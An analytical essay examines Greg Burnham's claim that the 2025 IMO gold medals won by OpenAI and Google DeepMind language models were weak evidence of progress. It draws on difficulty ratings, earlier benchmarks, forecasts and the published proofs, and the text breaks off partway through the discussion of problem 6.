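# Greg Burnham's "We didn't learn much from the IMO": how much the 2025 AI gold medals showed

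## The contest, Burnham's forecast and the July 2025 results

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published Greg Burnham's essay *We didn't learn much from the IMO* on 7 August 2025. Burnham argued that the gold-medal scores of two AI systems at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) were weak evidence of progress in AI mathematics. The systems, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each solved five of the six problems. According to Burnham, those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved, so the exam had no problems of intermediate difficulty that might have revealed a new ability.

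### The contest and its medals

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), they have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days, and may bring only writing and drawing instruments. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). P1 and P4, which open the two days, are usually the easiest, and P3 and P6 are usually the hardest.

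Contestants must write a proof for every problem. Two of the host's coordinators and the leader of the student's team agree on a whole-number mark from 0 to 7 for each of the six problems, so a perfect total is 42. Burnham noted in a preview of the contest for Epoch AI (2025) that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point.

Medals depend on rank. About half the contestants get one, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one in twelve contestants gets gold. The score needed for gold therefore depends on how well everyone does that year. According to the IMO's *Results*, the cutoff was 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Four complete solutions, worth 28 points, would have earned gold in 2021 but not in 2022.

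In 2025, 72 of the 630 contestants won gold. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), only 26 students scored above 35, so the other 46 gold medallists had exactly 35. A twelfth of the contestants would have been about 52, but no cutoff could have produced that number, because 35 gave 72 golds and 36 would have given 26. If the jury had chosen 36, five perfect proofs, worth 35 points, would have earned a silver.

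### The MOHS scale

Medals rank students against each other, so Burnham used the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), by US team coach Evan Chen, to measure how hard each problem was. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, rates problems in steps of 5. A 5 is the easiest problem acceptable at the IMO. At 25, the middle of the scale, members of the strongest teams might begin to have trouble. A 40 is too hard to be the second problem on either day. A 50 is "brutal", about the hardest problem a jury could set in a timed exam, and perhaps fewer than five students would solve it. The few problems rated above 50 are unfit for such an exam.

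The ratings are one expert's opinions, and Chen warns readers, "These ratings are a whole lot of nonsense. Don't take them seriously." Chen consults the contest statistics but gives more weight to the experience of solving a problem. P3 of 2017 had an average mark of 0.042 out of 7, but Chen rated it 40, the same as that year's P2, reasoning that P2 had used up the students' time.

The scale also measures difficulty for a well-trained human. Chen counts fiddly detail towards difficulty, so a problem that can be solved by a long but routine calculation may still get a high rating. That is reasonable for students working by hand under a time limit, but it's a less obvious guide to what machines find difficult, because they can do pages of algebra quickly.

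In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen (2024) complained that the ratings had set off endless heated arguments among students, and advised more advanced students to stop using the scale. Under the post, though, Chen told a reader that using it as a rough filter seemed fine. Burnham conceded that the ratings were subjective but called them "as close to an authoritative expert opinion as we can get".

### AI at the olympiads before July 2025

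Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems together scored 28 points at the 2024 IMO, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, solved a fourth. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions.

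| 2024 problem | Field | MOHS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof solved it |
| P2 | Number theory | 25 | AlphaProof solved it |
| P3 | Combinatorics | 45 | Unsolved |
| P4 | Geometry | 10 | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it |
| P5 | Combinatorics | 35 | Unsolved |
| P6 | Algebra | 40 | AlphaProof solved it |

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A neural network takes in the current state of a proof, proposes next steps and estimates how much remains to do. A search program follows the more promising branches, and Lean rejects invalid steps. The network improved by trial and error on about 80 million formal statements. For the hardest problems, the system also generated variants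 of each problem and trained on them, sometimes for days.

The conditions differed from those the students faced. People translated the problems into formal language beforehand, and while one solution took minutes, others took up to three days. Burnham didn't think the time mattered much, since engineers can usually speed up a method that works.

Burnham did care how AlphaProof had solved P6. Only five contestants solved that problem, and Google DeepMind called it the hardest of the contest, though Chen rated P3 harder, as the table shows. Solvers must use a given property of a function to prove another. A human would establish general facts about the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice, and build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly, producing what Burnham described as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. The proof was valid, but it resembled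 none of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders. Burnham suspected that this approach was a dead end for most interesting mathematics.

Gowers had been warmer in a comment that Google DeepMind published with the result. He called it "very impressive" that the program could find such a non-obvious construction, and said it went well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. The two failures give Burnham's reading some support, however. P3 and P5 were both combinatorics problems, and both seemed to require a contestant to see some deeper structure to make any progress, with no way to reach an answer by laborious routine work.

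Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems that power chatbots, were further behind. Developers had trained them largely on problems with short answers, which are easy to check, and the models were much weaker at writing proofs. The best recent comparison was the 2025 USAMO, the US national olympiad, which is similar to the IMO in difficulty and has the same format. MathArena, an academic project that tests released models on new contest problems, gave each model four attempts per problem and had people grade the proofs. In Burnham's summary, models could solve only P1 and P4. Google then announced in May that Deep Think, a high-compute mode of its Gemini model that was not yet public, had also solved P2. Burnham also ran OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times on P5 of the 2024 IMO, and it never solved the problem.

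### What Burnham expected

Burnham's preview, which Epoch AI published shortly before the contest, already made most of his later argument. He wrote that medals are "a fickle metric" because AI systems and people find problems difficult for different reasons, while the gold cutoff depends only on how the people do. An AI system could win gold with abilities it already had if the exam was full of problems that suit machines and trouble students, and a real advance could go unnoticed if the mix was the opposite.

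He looked instead at what the harder problems demand beyond careful proof and a good knowledge of the olympiad curriculum:

- **Abstraction** is the need to derive general truths about the subject, where working through formulas won't do.
- **Creativity** is the need to come up with something new, as opposed to applying background knowledge directly.
- **Depth** is the number of steps a solution takes.

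The hardest problems combine them, with many steps that each require a new abstraction. Creativity interested Burnham most because it bears on how far AI systems can go beyond their training data, and therefore on whether they might produce breakthroughs in other fields.

On this view, the meaning of a gold medal depended on whether the problems could be solved by grinding. If AlphaProof won gold by grinding through five or six suitable problems, the result would make headlines, but observers would learn almost nothing from it. This was plausible because 2024 had been a slightly unlucky year for AlphaProof. Eight of the previous ten IMOs had at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had two as hard as that year's P5. With a more favorable selection of problems, AlphaProof could gain points without having improved at all. If it solved five or six problems on an exam that did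 not allow grinding, that would be a new achievement.

Solving three or four problems would be incremental progress for an LLM, unless one of them needed the kind of creativity that P5 required in 2024. Solving P3 or P6 would at least be a leap in proof-writing, because such proofs are long. If the solution was also creative and abstract, Burnham wrote, "we're in 'wow' territory".

Burnham discounted geometry almost entirely, because AlphaGeometry 2 was too specialised to show much about AI in general and LLMs tended to convert geometry problems into coordinates and solve them with laborious algebra. He also worried that an LLM might have read the journal article that inspired a problem, which no organiser would expect of a teenager, and so could skip the hard part. On one USAMO problem, several models had recognised a link to Gabriel graphs, though this didn't lead them to a solution. The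 only remedy he could offer was to read the proofs.

Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result at all, with nearly all of that chance in the grinding scenario. He gave a 5% chance that AlphaProof would impress with its creativity. He put the chance that at least one LLM, most likely Deep Think, would solve three problems at 60%, and expected that score to earn a bronze or silver medal. He gave a 5% chance that an LLM would produce either a qualitatively creative solution or any solution to P3 or P6. He gave no separate forecast for an LLM solving five problems, but any five must include P3 or P6, so the last forecast implied a chance of at most 5%.

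### The results

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July 2025 on Australia's Sunshine Coast. OpenAI announced its score on Saturday 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed on the Monday. Both scored 35 out of 42, with full marks on P1 to P5 and nothing on P6. Prediction markets had rated an AI gold that year unlikely, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a round-up of statements and reactions. Both entries were LLMs that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Google's announcement gave no AlphaProof score, so the 70% forecast went untested.

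Google's entry was an advanced version of Deep Think, which explores several lines of solution in parallel and combines them before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it finished within the 4.5-hour limit. They also said that Google had trained this version further on theorem-proving and multi-step reasoning data, given it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general tips on approaching IMO problems to its instructions.

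OpenAI used an unreleased, experimental general-purpose reasoning model. Scientific American reported that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. It offered no solution to P6, and Alexander Wei of OpenAI said that it "knew" it did not have a correct one. Google's system had no tools or internet access either. The software developer Simon Willison added that Lean would have counted as a tool and that neither company used it, in a blog post with the same title as Google's, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

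Different graders marked Google's and OpenAI's proofs. IMO coordinators marked Google's by the criteria they applied to the students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who had to agree unanimously on each mark. On a Lean discussion forum that June, Joseph Myers pointed out that a proper comparison with human scores requires the same mark schemes, which are not public, so developers should arrange for IMO coordinators to do the marking (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the IMO had invited the company only to a formal contest in Lean, which it declined, and had never raised a natural-language option. Still, OpenAI posted its proofs online for anyone to check, and Burnham took both sets of five solutions as correct.

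Even the official marks covered only the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported Dolinar's statement that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Such things matter because, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained, a team of students who could not reliably win bronze might reliably win gold if they could work together, take hints from their leader and submit only the best of six attempts. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose method the developers had not disclosed in advance. These are good reasons not to rank either system against the students or against the other system, but they cast less doubt on the simpler finding that an LLM could produce five correct proofs without outside tools.

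On P6, a tiling problem, most students did no better than the AI systems. Willison counted six contestants out of 630 with full marks, 55 with partial marks and 569 with zero. But P6 separated the best students from the AI systems. The 26 students who finished ahead all earned points on it, because a score above 35 requires points on all six problems. Chen rated its difficulty 50 and none of the other five problems above 25.

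## Why Burnham judged the gold medals weak evidence, and who disagreed

Burnham's argument starts from the gap in difficulty between P6 and the other problems. He called this part the outside view because it relies only on the difficulty ratings and the record of earlier AI systems, not on anyone's reading of the proofs.

### The argument from the ratings

Chen's difficulty ratings for the 2025 problems, from P1 to P6, were 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. The exam had one hard problem instead of the usual two, and no problems rated between 25 and 50. Chen's ratings go back to 2000, and in the Epoch AI essay Burnham counted only one other year with at least five problems rated 25 or below. Only two other problems in that period were rated 50.

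Taken at face value, solving five of the six problems puts AI's ability somewhere between "medium" and "brutal" difficulty. Burnham thought people already knew that AI could solve medium problems. Failing a brutal problem rules out only extremely rapid progress.

The 2025 score could not distinguish between some systems of very different ability. Suppose three systems solve every problem up to difficulty ratings of 15, 30 and 45 respectively, and none above. In 2025 the first would have solved P1, P4 and P5 for 21 points, a bronze. The other two would both have solved P1 to P5 and won gold with identical scores. A single problem rated 40 would have separated them. So would the 2024 exam, on which the second system would have solved three problems and won bronze, while the third would have solved all six.

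Suppose an observer had given these ceilings chances of 30%, 60% and 10% before the 2025 exam. A score of five eliminates the ceiling of 15. The chances of the other two rise to about 86% and 14%, but a ceiling of 30 is still six times as likely as a ceiling of 45. So the observer has learned something, but not whether AI can solve hard problems. An observer who had already excluded the ceiling of 15 would have learned nothing.

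Burnham accepted that how much the medals showed depended on what people already believed. He wrote that anyone who didn't know AI could solve easy-to-medium olympiad problems should certainly change their mind, but he claimed that evidence of this ability had been public for months.

### What AI could already solve

Burnham's main evidence was Deep Think's solution to P2 of the 2025 USAMO, which Google had announced in May. It had a MOHS rating of 30, higher than any of the five problems solved in July. Even the May result didn't surprise Burnham. No model did well at first when the USAMO took place in March, but he wrote at the time that available models such as OpenAI's o3-mini had much of what a solution required and that minor improvements would probably be enough.

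Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) supplied a second baseline in *MathArena* by giving the 2025 IMO problems to released models. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and judged them itself in a knockout tournament. Two human graders independently marked the winning proof. The team did this four times per problem and averaged the marks.

The knockout stage helped a great deal. One grader looked through some of the raw proofs, found many of them very weak, and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the knockout stage. The stage was also expensive, with GPT-5's 24 final answers costing about $200.

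The table gives the average marks out of 7, next to the marks of the two gold-medal systems.

| Problem | Field | MOHS | Best model released before the contest | GPT-5, released after it | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 7 |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 7 |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
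| P5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points, the most of any model that predated the contest. GPT-5 later scored 16.0. Both fell short of the 19 points needed for bronze, but Burnham thought the results "weren't half bad". Gemini had sometimes solved P3, the hardest of the first five problems, and had earned substantial partial credit on P4 and P5, where MathArena described the remaining faults as relatively minor. Burnham argued that if a public model could get that far, an experimental one that still failed P6 had little room to show anything new.

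This is a weaker argument than the one from Deep Think. The experimental systems scored more than 20 points above Gemini, a gap that *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* also noted. The marks in the table also don't fall as the difficulty ratings rise. The released models failed nearly every attempt at P1, which Chen rated the easiest problem on the exam. Gemini did best on P3, and no model made real progress on P2.

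So Burnham's statement that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve is correct on Chen's scale. It is less certain for LLM difficulty, which Burnham had warned can be quite different. For P1 and P2, the ratings alone aren't enough to support his conclusion, and he needed to look at the proofs.

The third baseline was AlphaProof's solution to P6 of the 2024 IMO, which had a difficulty rating of 40. Burnham had hoped to see whether LLMs could match it, but the 2025 exam had no problem near that difficulty. He pointed out that the AI company Harmonic had the same bad luck. Its system, which writes formal proofs as AlphaProof does, also solved the five easier problems but had no chance to show that it could beat AlphaProof's record.

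### Gold with released models

In a footnote, Burnham mentioned a professor at UCLA who had reported a gold-level score from Gemini 2.5 Pro with no additional training. This was Lin Yang. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a procedure built entirely from prompts:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
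2. It reviews and improves its own draft.
3. The same model, now acting as a verifier, goes through the draft line by line and lists critical errors and gaps in justification.
4. Optionally, it checks that list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution, which goes back to the verifier.

The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes verification five times. If serious faults persist, the procedure rejects the solution and can start over.

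Part of the benefit is more room to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning at a time, and Huang and Yang found that it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Each later step lets it use up to 32,768 more.

The pipeline solved P1 to P5 and failed on P6 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite MathArena's best-of-32 scores of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% for the same three models. (The Grok 4 figure does not match the MathArena paper, which reports 5 points out of 42, or about 12%.) MathArena later ran the pipeline with Gemini on a university contest held after Huang and Yang released their code. The pipeline scored 94.5%, third among 434 human participants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7%.

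This is good support for Burnham's main claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both came out before the contest, so by July public models could already solve these five problems, given a better way of using them.

In their first experiments, however, Huang and Yang gave Gemini hints to use induction on P1 and coordinates on P2. Gemini had scored almost nothing on these two problems in MathArena's test. Choosing the right general approach is part of solving a problem, so the early results were less impressive on the problems where Burnham most needed support. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and still got solutions to both, though this took more computation. They concluded that the hints had only reduced the amount of search needed. The final evidence favours Burnham, though it wasn't available when he wrote the essay.

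It also leaves open how fast AI was improving. If public models could already reach gold with some help in July 2025, the improvement had come earlier than people thought, but that doesn't mean it was small.

### The 5% forecast

Most commentators had already given their views on the medals when the essay appeared on 7 August, and few published replies name it. The arguments against its position come mostly from July, when people were reacting to the announcements or comparing them with Burnham's preview.

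Burnham seems most open to criticism over his preview, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Two LLMs solved P3, an outcome among those he had given a 5% chance in total, and he had written in the preview that this would be at least "a leap forward" in proof-writing. In his August essay, he calls the same result incremental and doesn't return to the forecast. A reader could fairly suspect that he changed his standard after seeing the result.

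The defence is that this P3 was unusually easy. A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a July 2025 thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, put the chance of a P3 this easy at about 8%, and concluded that the problem itself explained much of the surprise in the result. The ratings go back only to 2000, so they can't support a precise figure; 8% of about 25 exams is two exams. But the students' marks are also evidence that P3 was easy, and they don't depend on Chen's judgement. Burnham noted in July that over 15% of contestants had solved P3, a higher share than for any P3 in the previous ten years (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces his post).

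Burnham had given a 60% chance to some LLM solving three problems. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that an LLM's chance on a P3 as easy as this one was about the same. Then easy P3s alone would produce a solution in 60% of 8% of years, or almost 5%. That would account for his entire 5% forecast, with nothing left for a solution to a harder P3, a solution to P6, or a creative answer to some other problem. So the forecast was probably a little low even on his own assumptions. But the calculation also supports his later verdict, because once we know that P3 was easy, the probability of an LLM solving it goes from very small to better than even, and a solution is no longer a sign of a leap.

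Burnham originally expected a leap because of the length of such proofs. That reason also no longer applies, because it was an assumption about the hard problems, which are usually P3 and P6.

The low rating is a weaker reason to discount the whole score. Burnham expected three solutions and saw five, all with full marks. He was franker about this in his first reaction, in July, when he wrote that LLMs had improved at proofs and "I didn't expect that so soon," but overall he called the result clear progress that was not too surprising. In the August essay, he describes the improvement as a gain in reliability and no longer says it surprised him.

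Burnham was at least consistent about what a medal would mean. In his preview, he wrote that a silver or gold from an LLM would show that LLMs were getting better at proofs and had probably closed some of the gap with AlphaProof. He thought this progress would help mathematicians, but not clearly anyone else.

### Whether the method was the real news

Other people had noticed that the exam was easy before the essay came out. One commenter in the LessWrong thread noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes solved P3 and that Deep Think had solved a problem with a higher rating, but still called the gold an achievement. The commenter who gave the 8% estimate was "somewhat less impressed" for similar reasons, and thought the only real barriers were P1 and P2. The July round-up *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also granted that the scores were perhaps not terribly impressive because P3 was so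 easy.

But the round-up's author still thought the result was a very big deal, because LLMs had achieved it without the specialised systems that Google had needed in 2024. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said on 19 July that the company's model had not reached this level through "narrow, task-specific methodology". Wei credited general advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and in using more computing power while the model works on a problem.

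Wei's colleague Noam Brown said the new techniques made LLMs much better at hard-to-check tasks, such as multi-page proofs that take an expert to grade. If OpenAI had found a way to train on such tasks, the same method might improve AI in many fields where answers can't be graded automatically, which would matter far more than a few extra points at the IMO.

Wei also argued from the time the best humans need per problem, which is about one minute for MATH (an older benchmark), about ten minutes for the AIME (a US qualifying exam) and about 100 minutes for the IMO. The round-up presented this as a tenfold step that further steps would probably follow. The easy exam weakens this argument too. Nine hours for six problems averages 90 minutes each, but strong students presumably needed less for most of the five that the AI systems solved.

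One participant in the LessWrong thread disputed the claim of generality, objecting that proofs are not really hard to check because one can in principle translate them into a formal language and run a checker. Training might therefore have built something like an internal proof-checker into the model, which would be of little use for running a business or planning an experiment. The participant added that the model could have been trained on proofs even if no task-specific methods were used. Another replied that Brown had only meant that proofs are substantially harder to check than numerical answers. That is true, but it wouldn't show whether the method would carry over to other fields.

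The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in July. He said everyone was assuming that OpenAI's model was far more general than Google's 2024 system, though nobody outside OpenAI had seen direct evidence of this. Google's claim to generality was more modest, since Google DeepMind (2025) had disclosed that its model was given tips for the IMO and extra training on proofs.

Burnham's argument is compatible with the enthusiasts' view. He allowed that the new models might well have new capabilities and said only that this exam couldn't reveal them. Six mathematics problems are a poor test of whether a training method works outside mathematics, so people who believed that it did had to rely on OpenAI's description. Huang and Yang showed that a general-purpose LLM can solve these five problems without tools, which makes that part of the story easier to believe but also less remarkable,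 because they needed no new training method.

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, had a better argument for calling the result new. Public LLMs in July often found the right answer to a hard problem but couldn't write a reliable proof, so a system that could do so had an ability they lacked. In a 21 July comment on *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* (Halberstadt, 2025), Nesov called the details of Google's entry even more surprising than those of OpenAI's. Nesov's view was that Google's system could now write good proofs automatically, and that within months developers might use such proofs to teach ordinary models what a proof is.

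MathArena's results support the premise. Burnham saw the same improvement but considered it a gain in reliability, so he and Nesov disagree mainly about whether doing something dependably, after doing it only occasionally, counts as a new capability. The added reliability surely matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to use the proofs, but it matters very little to someone who wants to know whether AI can invent new ideas.

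### Who was surprised

The medals surprised many people, which suggests that people learned something from them. Cole Wyeth wrote on LessWrong that the headline result was "not an update for anyone paying attention". Garrett Baker replied that expecting a result eventually is very different from expecting it now and from this company, and pointed to a prediction market that was at about 40% just before the news.

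Wyeth answered that the same market had earlier been around 85% and had drifted down over the year, which suggested that traders expected an AI gold but not within the next few months. He thought the exact date depended on developers' effort and skill, and was weak evidence about the limits of LLMs. He conceded that he had updated slightly, because longer proofs might require some ability to pursue a goal over many steps.

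Longer-run forecasts fit this reading. According to figures in the July round-up, the median forecast for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. The gold came about a year ahead of the 2024 forecast. Anyone who still expected it in 2043 had a lot to learn from it, but forecasts had mostly shifted before the exam.

A prediction market on whether an AI would win gold is also a bad measure of how much LLMs surprised people. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, many forecasts did not distinguish between an LLM and a system like AlphaProof. Burnham had thought AlphaProof was likely to win gold, and that would probably not have impressed him.

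The surprise inside OpenAI is harder to explain away. Brown said the result was new even to many of the company's researchers, who usually know what its models can do months before the public. They seem to have been surprised that an untested technique had worked so quickly. Few of them can have been surprised that AI could solve a medium olympiad problem, since they presumably had good information about the company's earlier models. The technique's quick success was real evidence of progress for people who knew what the technique was, but outsiders had only the score and a few posts about it.

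In February 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already said how much an AI gold would change his forecasts. In a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 below 8% and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%. Christiano said that losing the bet might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would raise it by less if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened in 2025. Christiano's rule gives the medals more weight than Burnham did, mainly because Christiano based it on what people knew in early 2022, while Burnham compared the medals with what people knew in May 2025.

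## What the problems demanded and how the AI systems solved them

Difficulty ratings can't show how a system solved a problem, so Burnham also took what he called the inside view, reading the problems and the proofs that OpenAI and Google had published. He hoped to find a problem that needed creativity or conceptual thinking but wasn't very hard for people. According to his Epoch AI essay, none of the five solved problems was like that, because an obvious approach worked on each. P6, by contrast, needed just about every skill that olympiad problems test.

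### P1: sunny lines

P1 was the easiest problem for people, but Burnham thought it might be the most interesting one for AI. The points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1, form a triangle with n points along each side. Together, n different lines must pass through every point. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find every possible number of sunny lines for each n from 3 upwards.

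The answer is always 0, 1 or 3. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, starts with the points on the edge of the triangle. There are 3n − 3 of them (n on each side, minus 3 because each corner belongs to two sides). A line that doesn't run along a side meets the edge at most twice, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge points. When n is 4, they cover at most 8 of the 9 points, so at least one line must run along a side. The same holds for every larger n.

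Deleting that line and the points on it leaves a triangle one size smaller, with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines, since a side line is never sunny. Repeating this reduces every case to n = 3, with three lines and six points. If one of the three lines runs along a side, the other two must cover the remaining three points. One of them passes through two of those points and so isn't sunny, while the other may or may not be. If no line runs along a side, each line must cover exactly two points, which is possible only with three sunny lines.

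Chen needs one sentence for the deletion step, while both LLMs used paragraphs of algebra. Burnham attributed the algebra to weak spatial intuition. A person can see that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, but the LLMs had to prove it with symbols. He guessed that they had only needed more thinking time to find this workaround, which would explain why the released models nearly always failed.

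The proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) only partly fits this explanation. It removes all the non-sunny lines at once. Suppose v of the lines are vertical. A column with no vertical line through it needs a separate line for each of its points, and only n − v lines are available. So the vertical lines must cover the v longest columns, and the same reasoning works in the other two directions. Removing these lines leaves k sunny lines to cover a triangle of size k. All the extra algebra is in this reduction. The proof then counts edge points exactly as Chen does and shows that k is at most 3. So the model did find the main geometric idea, and it stated in a single sentence that a line meets the edge at most twice.

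Burnham described the two AI proofs as logically similar. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* saw a bigger difference. One thought OpenAI's proof was "very human" and Google's less intuitive but much neater. Another doubted that Google's was much neater but liked the lemma about columns. Nobody can tell from a finished proof alone whether the model was working around a weakness or had just found a different route.

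The amount of work a model needs is better evidence. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another criticise them, for up to 15 rounds. This system differed from the two that won gold, but it solved the same five problems. The table compares the lengths of its proofs and Chen's in words, counting anything between spaces as a word.

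| Problem | Chen's proof (words) | GPT-5's proof (words) | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 321 | 1,105 | 9 |
| P2 | 495 | 490 | 7 |
| P3 | 320 | 604 | 3 |
| P4 | 599 | 690 | 6 |
| P5 | 434 | 434 | 5 |

P1 took the most rounds, and GPT-5's proof was more than three times as long as Chen's because it missed his shortcut. The comparison is a bit unfair because Chen writes tersely and the count excludes drawings, one of which supplies part of his P1 proof. Still, Burnham's explanation would predict this pattern.

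A system may also use algebra because the geometric argument is harder to write in a formal language, as happened with Harmonic's system for formal proofs. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) notes that it is obvious in a picture that a line meets the edge at most twice, but awkward to state in Lean. The system instead used an argument about permutations, unlike most human proofs the team had seen.

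### P3: a function with a divisibility rule

Of the five solved problems, P3 was the hardest for people. A function f assigns a positive whole number to every positive whole number, and f(a) must divide bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than c times n for any such f.

Because the rule holds for every pair of numbers, the obvious thing to do is to try particular pairs. Setting b = a shows that f(a) divides aᵃ − f(a)^f(a). It clearly divides the second term, so it must also divide aᵃ. In particular, if p is prime, then f(p) is either 1 or a power of p. The rest of Chen's proof, in Burnham's outline, continues in the same way:

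1. f(n) divides nⁿ for every n.
2. Either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
3. In the second case, f(n) is always a power of 2.
4. That power is at most four times the highest power of 2 that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n.
5. For some function and some n, f(n) equals 4n.

A good substitution settles step 3 quickly. If an odd prime p divided f(n), setting a = n and b = p would show that f(n), and therefore p, divides pⁿ − 1. That is impossible because p divides pⁿ. Step 4 sets b = 5, which shows that f(n) divides 5ⁿ − 1. The highest power of 2 that divides 5ⁿ − 1 is always four times the highest power of 2 that divides n. For n = 4, 5⁴ − 1 is 624, or 16 × 39.

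For step 5, Chen and Google DeepMind give the same function, which equals 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4 and 2 for every other even n. Since f(4) = 4 × 4, the answer is c = 4.

The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), by a former contestant who writes as "nor", calls P3 "absurdly easy" for its place in the exam but describes this last step, finding the example, as slightly tricky. The natural guess, making f(n) as large as step 4 allows for every even n, fails because f(2) would be 8, which doesn't divide 2² as step 1 requires. P3 took the blogger about 40 minutes, longer than any of the other four.

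Both AI proofs follow Chen's route with small variations. For step 2, Chen uses a theorem of Dirichlet about prime numbers, while Google's proof instead uses a short argument about the set of primes p where f(p) is greater than 1. *Aristotle* describes Harmonic's system defining the same set and presents this as the kind of helpful definition a human mathematician would invent. I wouldn't call the definition creative in Burnham's sense, because although it is sensible, it is nearly obvious after step 1, which shows that f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.

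### P2, P4 and P5

P4 concerns sequences in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors (divisors other than the number itself) of the number before it. From 72 the next number is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and 78 then repeats forever because 39 + 26 + 13 is also 78. Contestants must find every starting number for which the sequence continues forever. The solution is mostly careful casework, and the AI systems work through it much as people do.

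P5 is a game in which Alice and Bazza take turns naming nonnegative numbers. Alice must keep the sum of all the numbers so far at or below λ times the turn number, and Bazza must keep the sum of their squares at or below the turn number. Whoever can't move loses. Alice can force a win if λ is above 1/√2, and Bazza can if it is below. The winning strategies are simple. Alice names 0 until she can name a number large enough to leave Bazza without a move, while Bazza always names the largest number allowed.

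P2 asks for a proof that a certain line touches a certain circle, in a figure based on two overlapping circles. Burnham called it a "total grind" and wrote that the AI systems had ground through it. That seems right for OpenAI's proof, which Hyperbolic's *Math and AI* describes as 442 lines of brute-force coordinate geometry. It is less fair to Google's proof, which uses angles to work out how the main points are related, then adds a new point that completes a parallelogram. The line touches the circle at this new point, and Chen's proof is built around the same point. Google's proof later calculates lengths with vectors, and it uses coordinates for one small check, but a pure grind would not involve choosing a useful extra point.

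This doesn't weaken Burnham's conclusion much. *IMO 2025* also describes P2 as fairly mechanical and reports solving it in about ten minutes, and adding points to a figure is a standard olympiad technique.

### P6: tiling the grid

P6 starts with a 2025 by 2025 grid of squares. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles, of any size, that can be placed on it without overlaps so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

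The correct answer is 2,112 tiles, which Chen writes as 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3, where 45 is the square root of 2025. A natural first attempt is to leave the diagonal uncovered, which takes 4,048 tiles, with one strip in each of the top and bottom rows and two in each of the other 2,023 rows.

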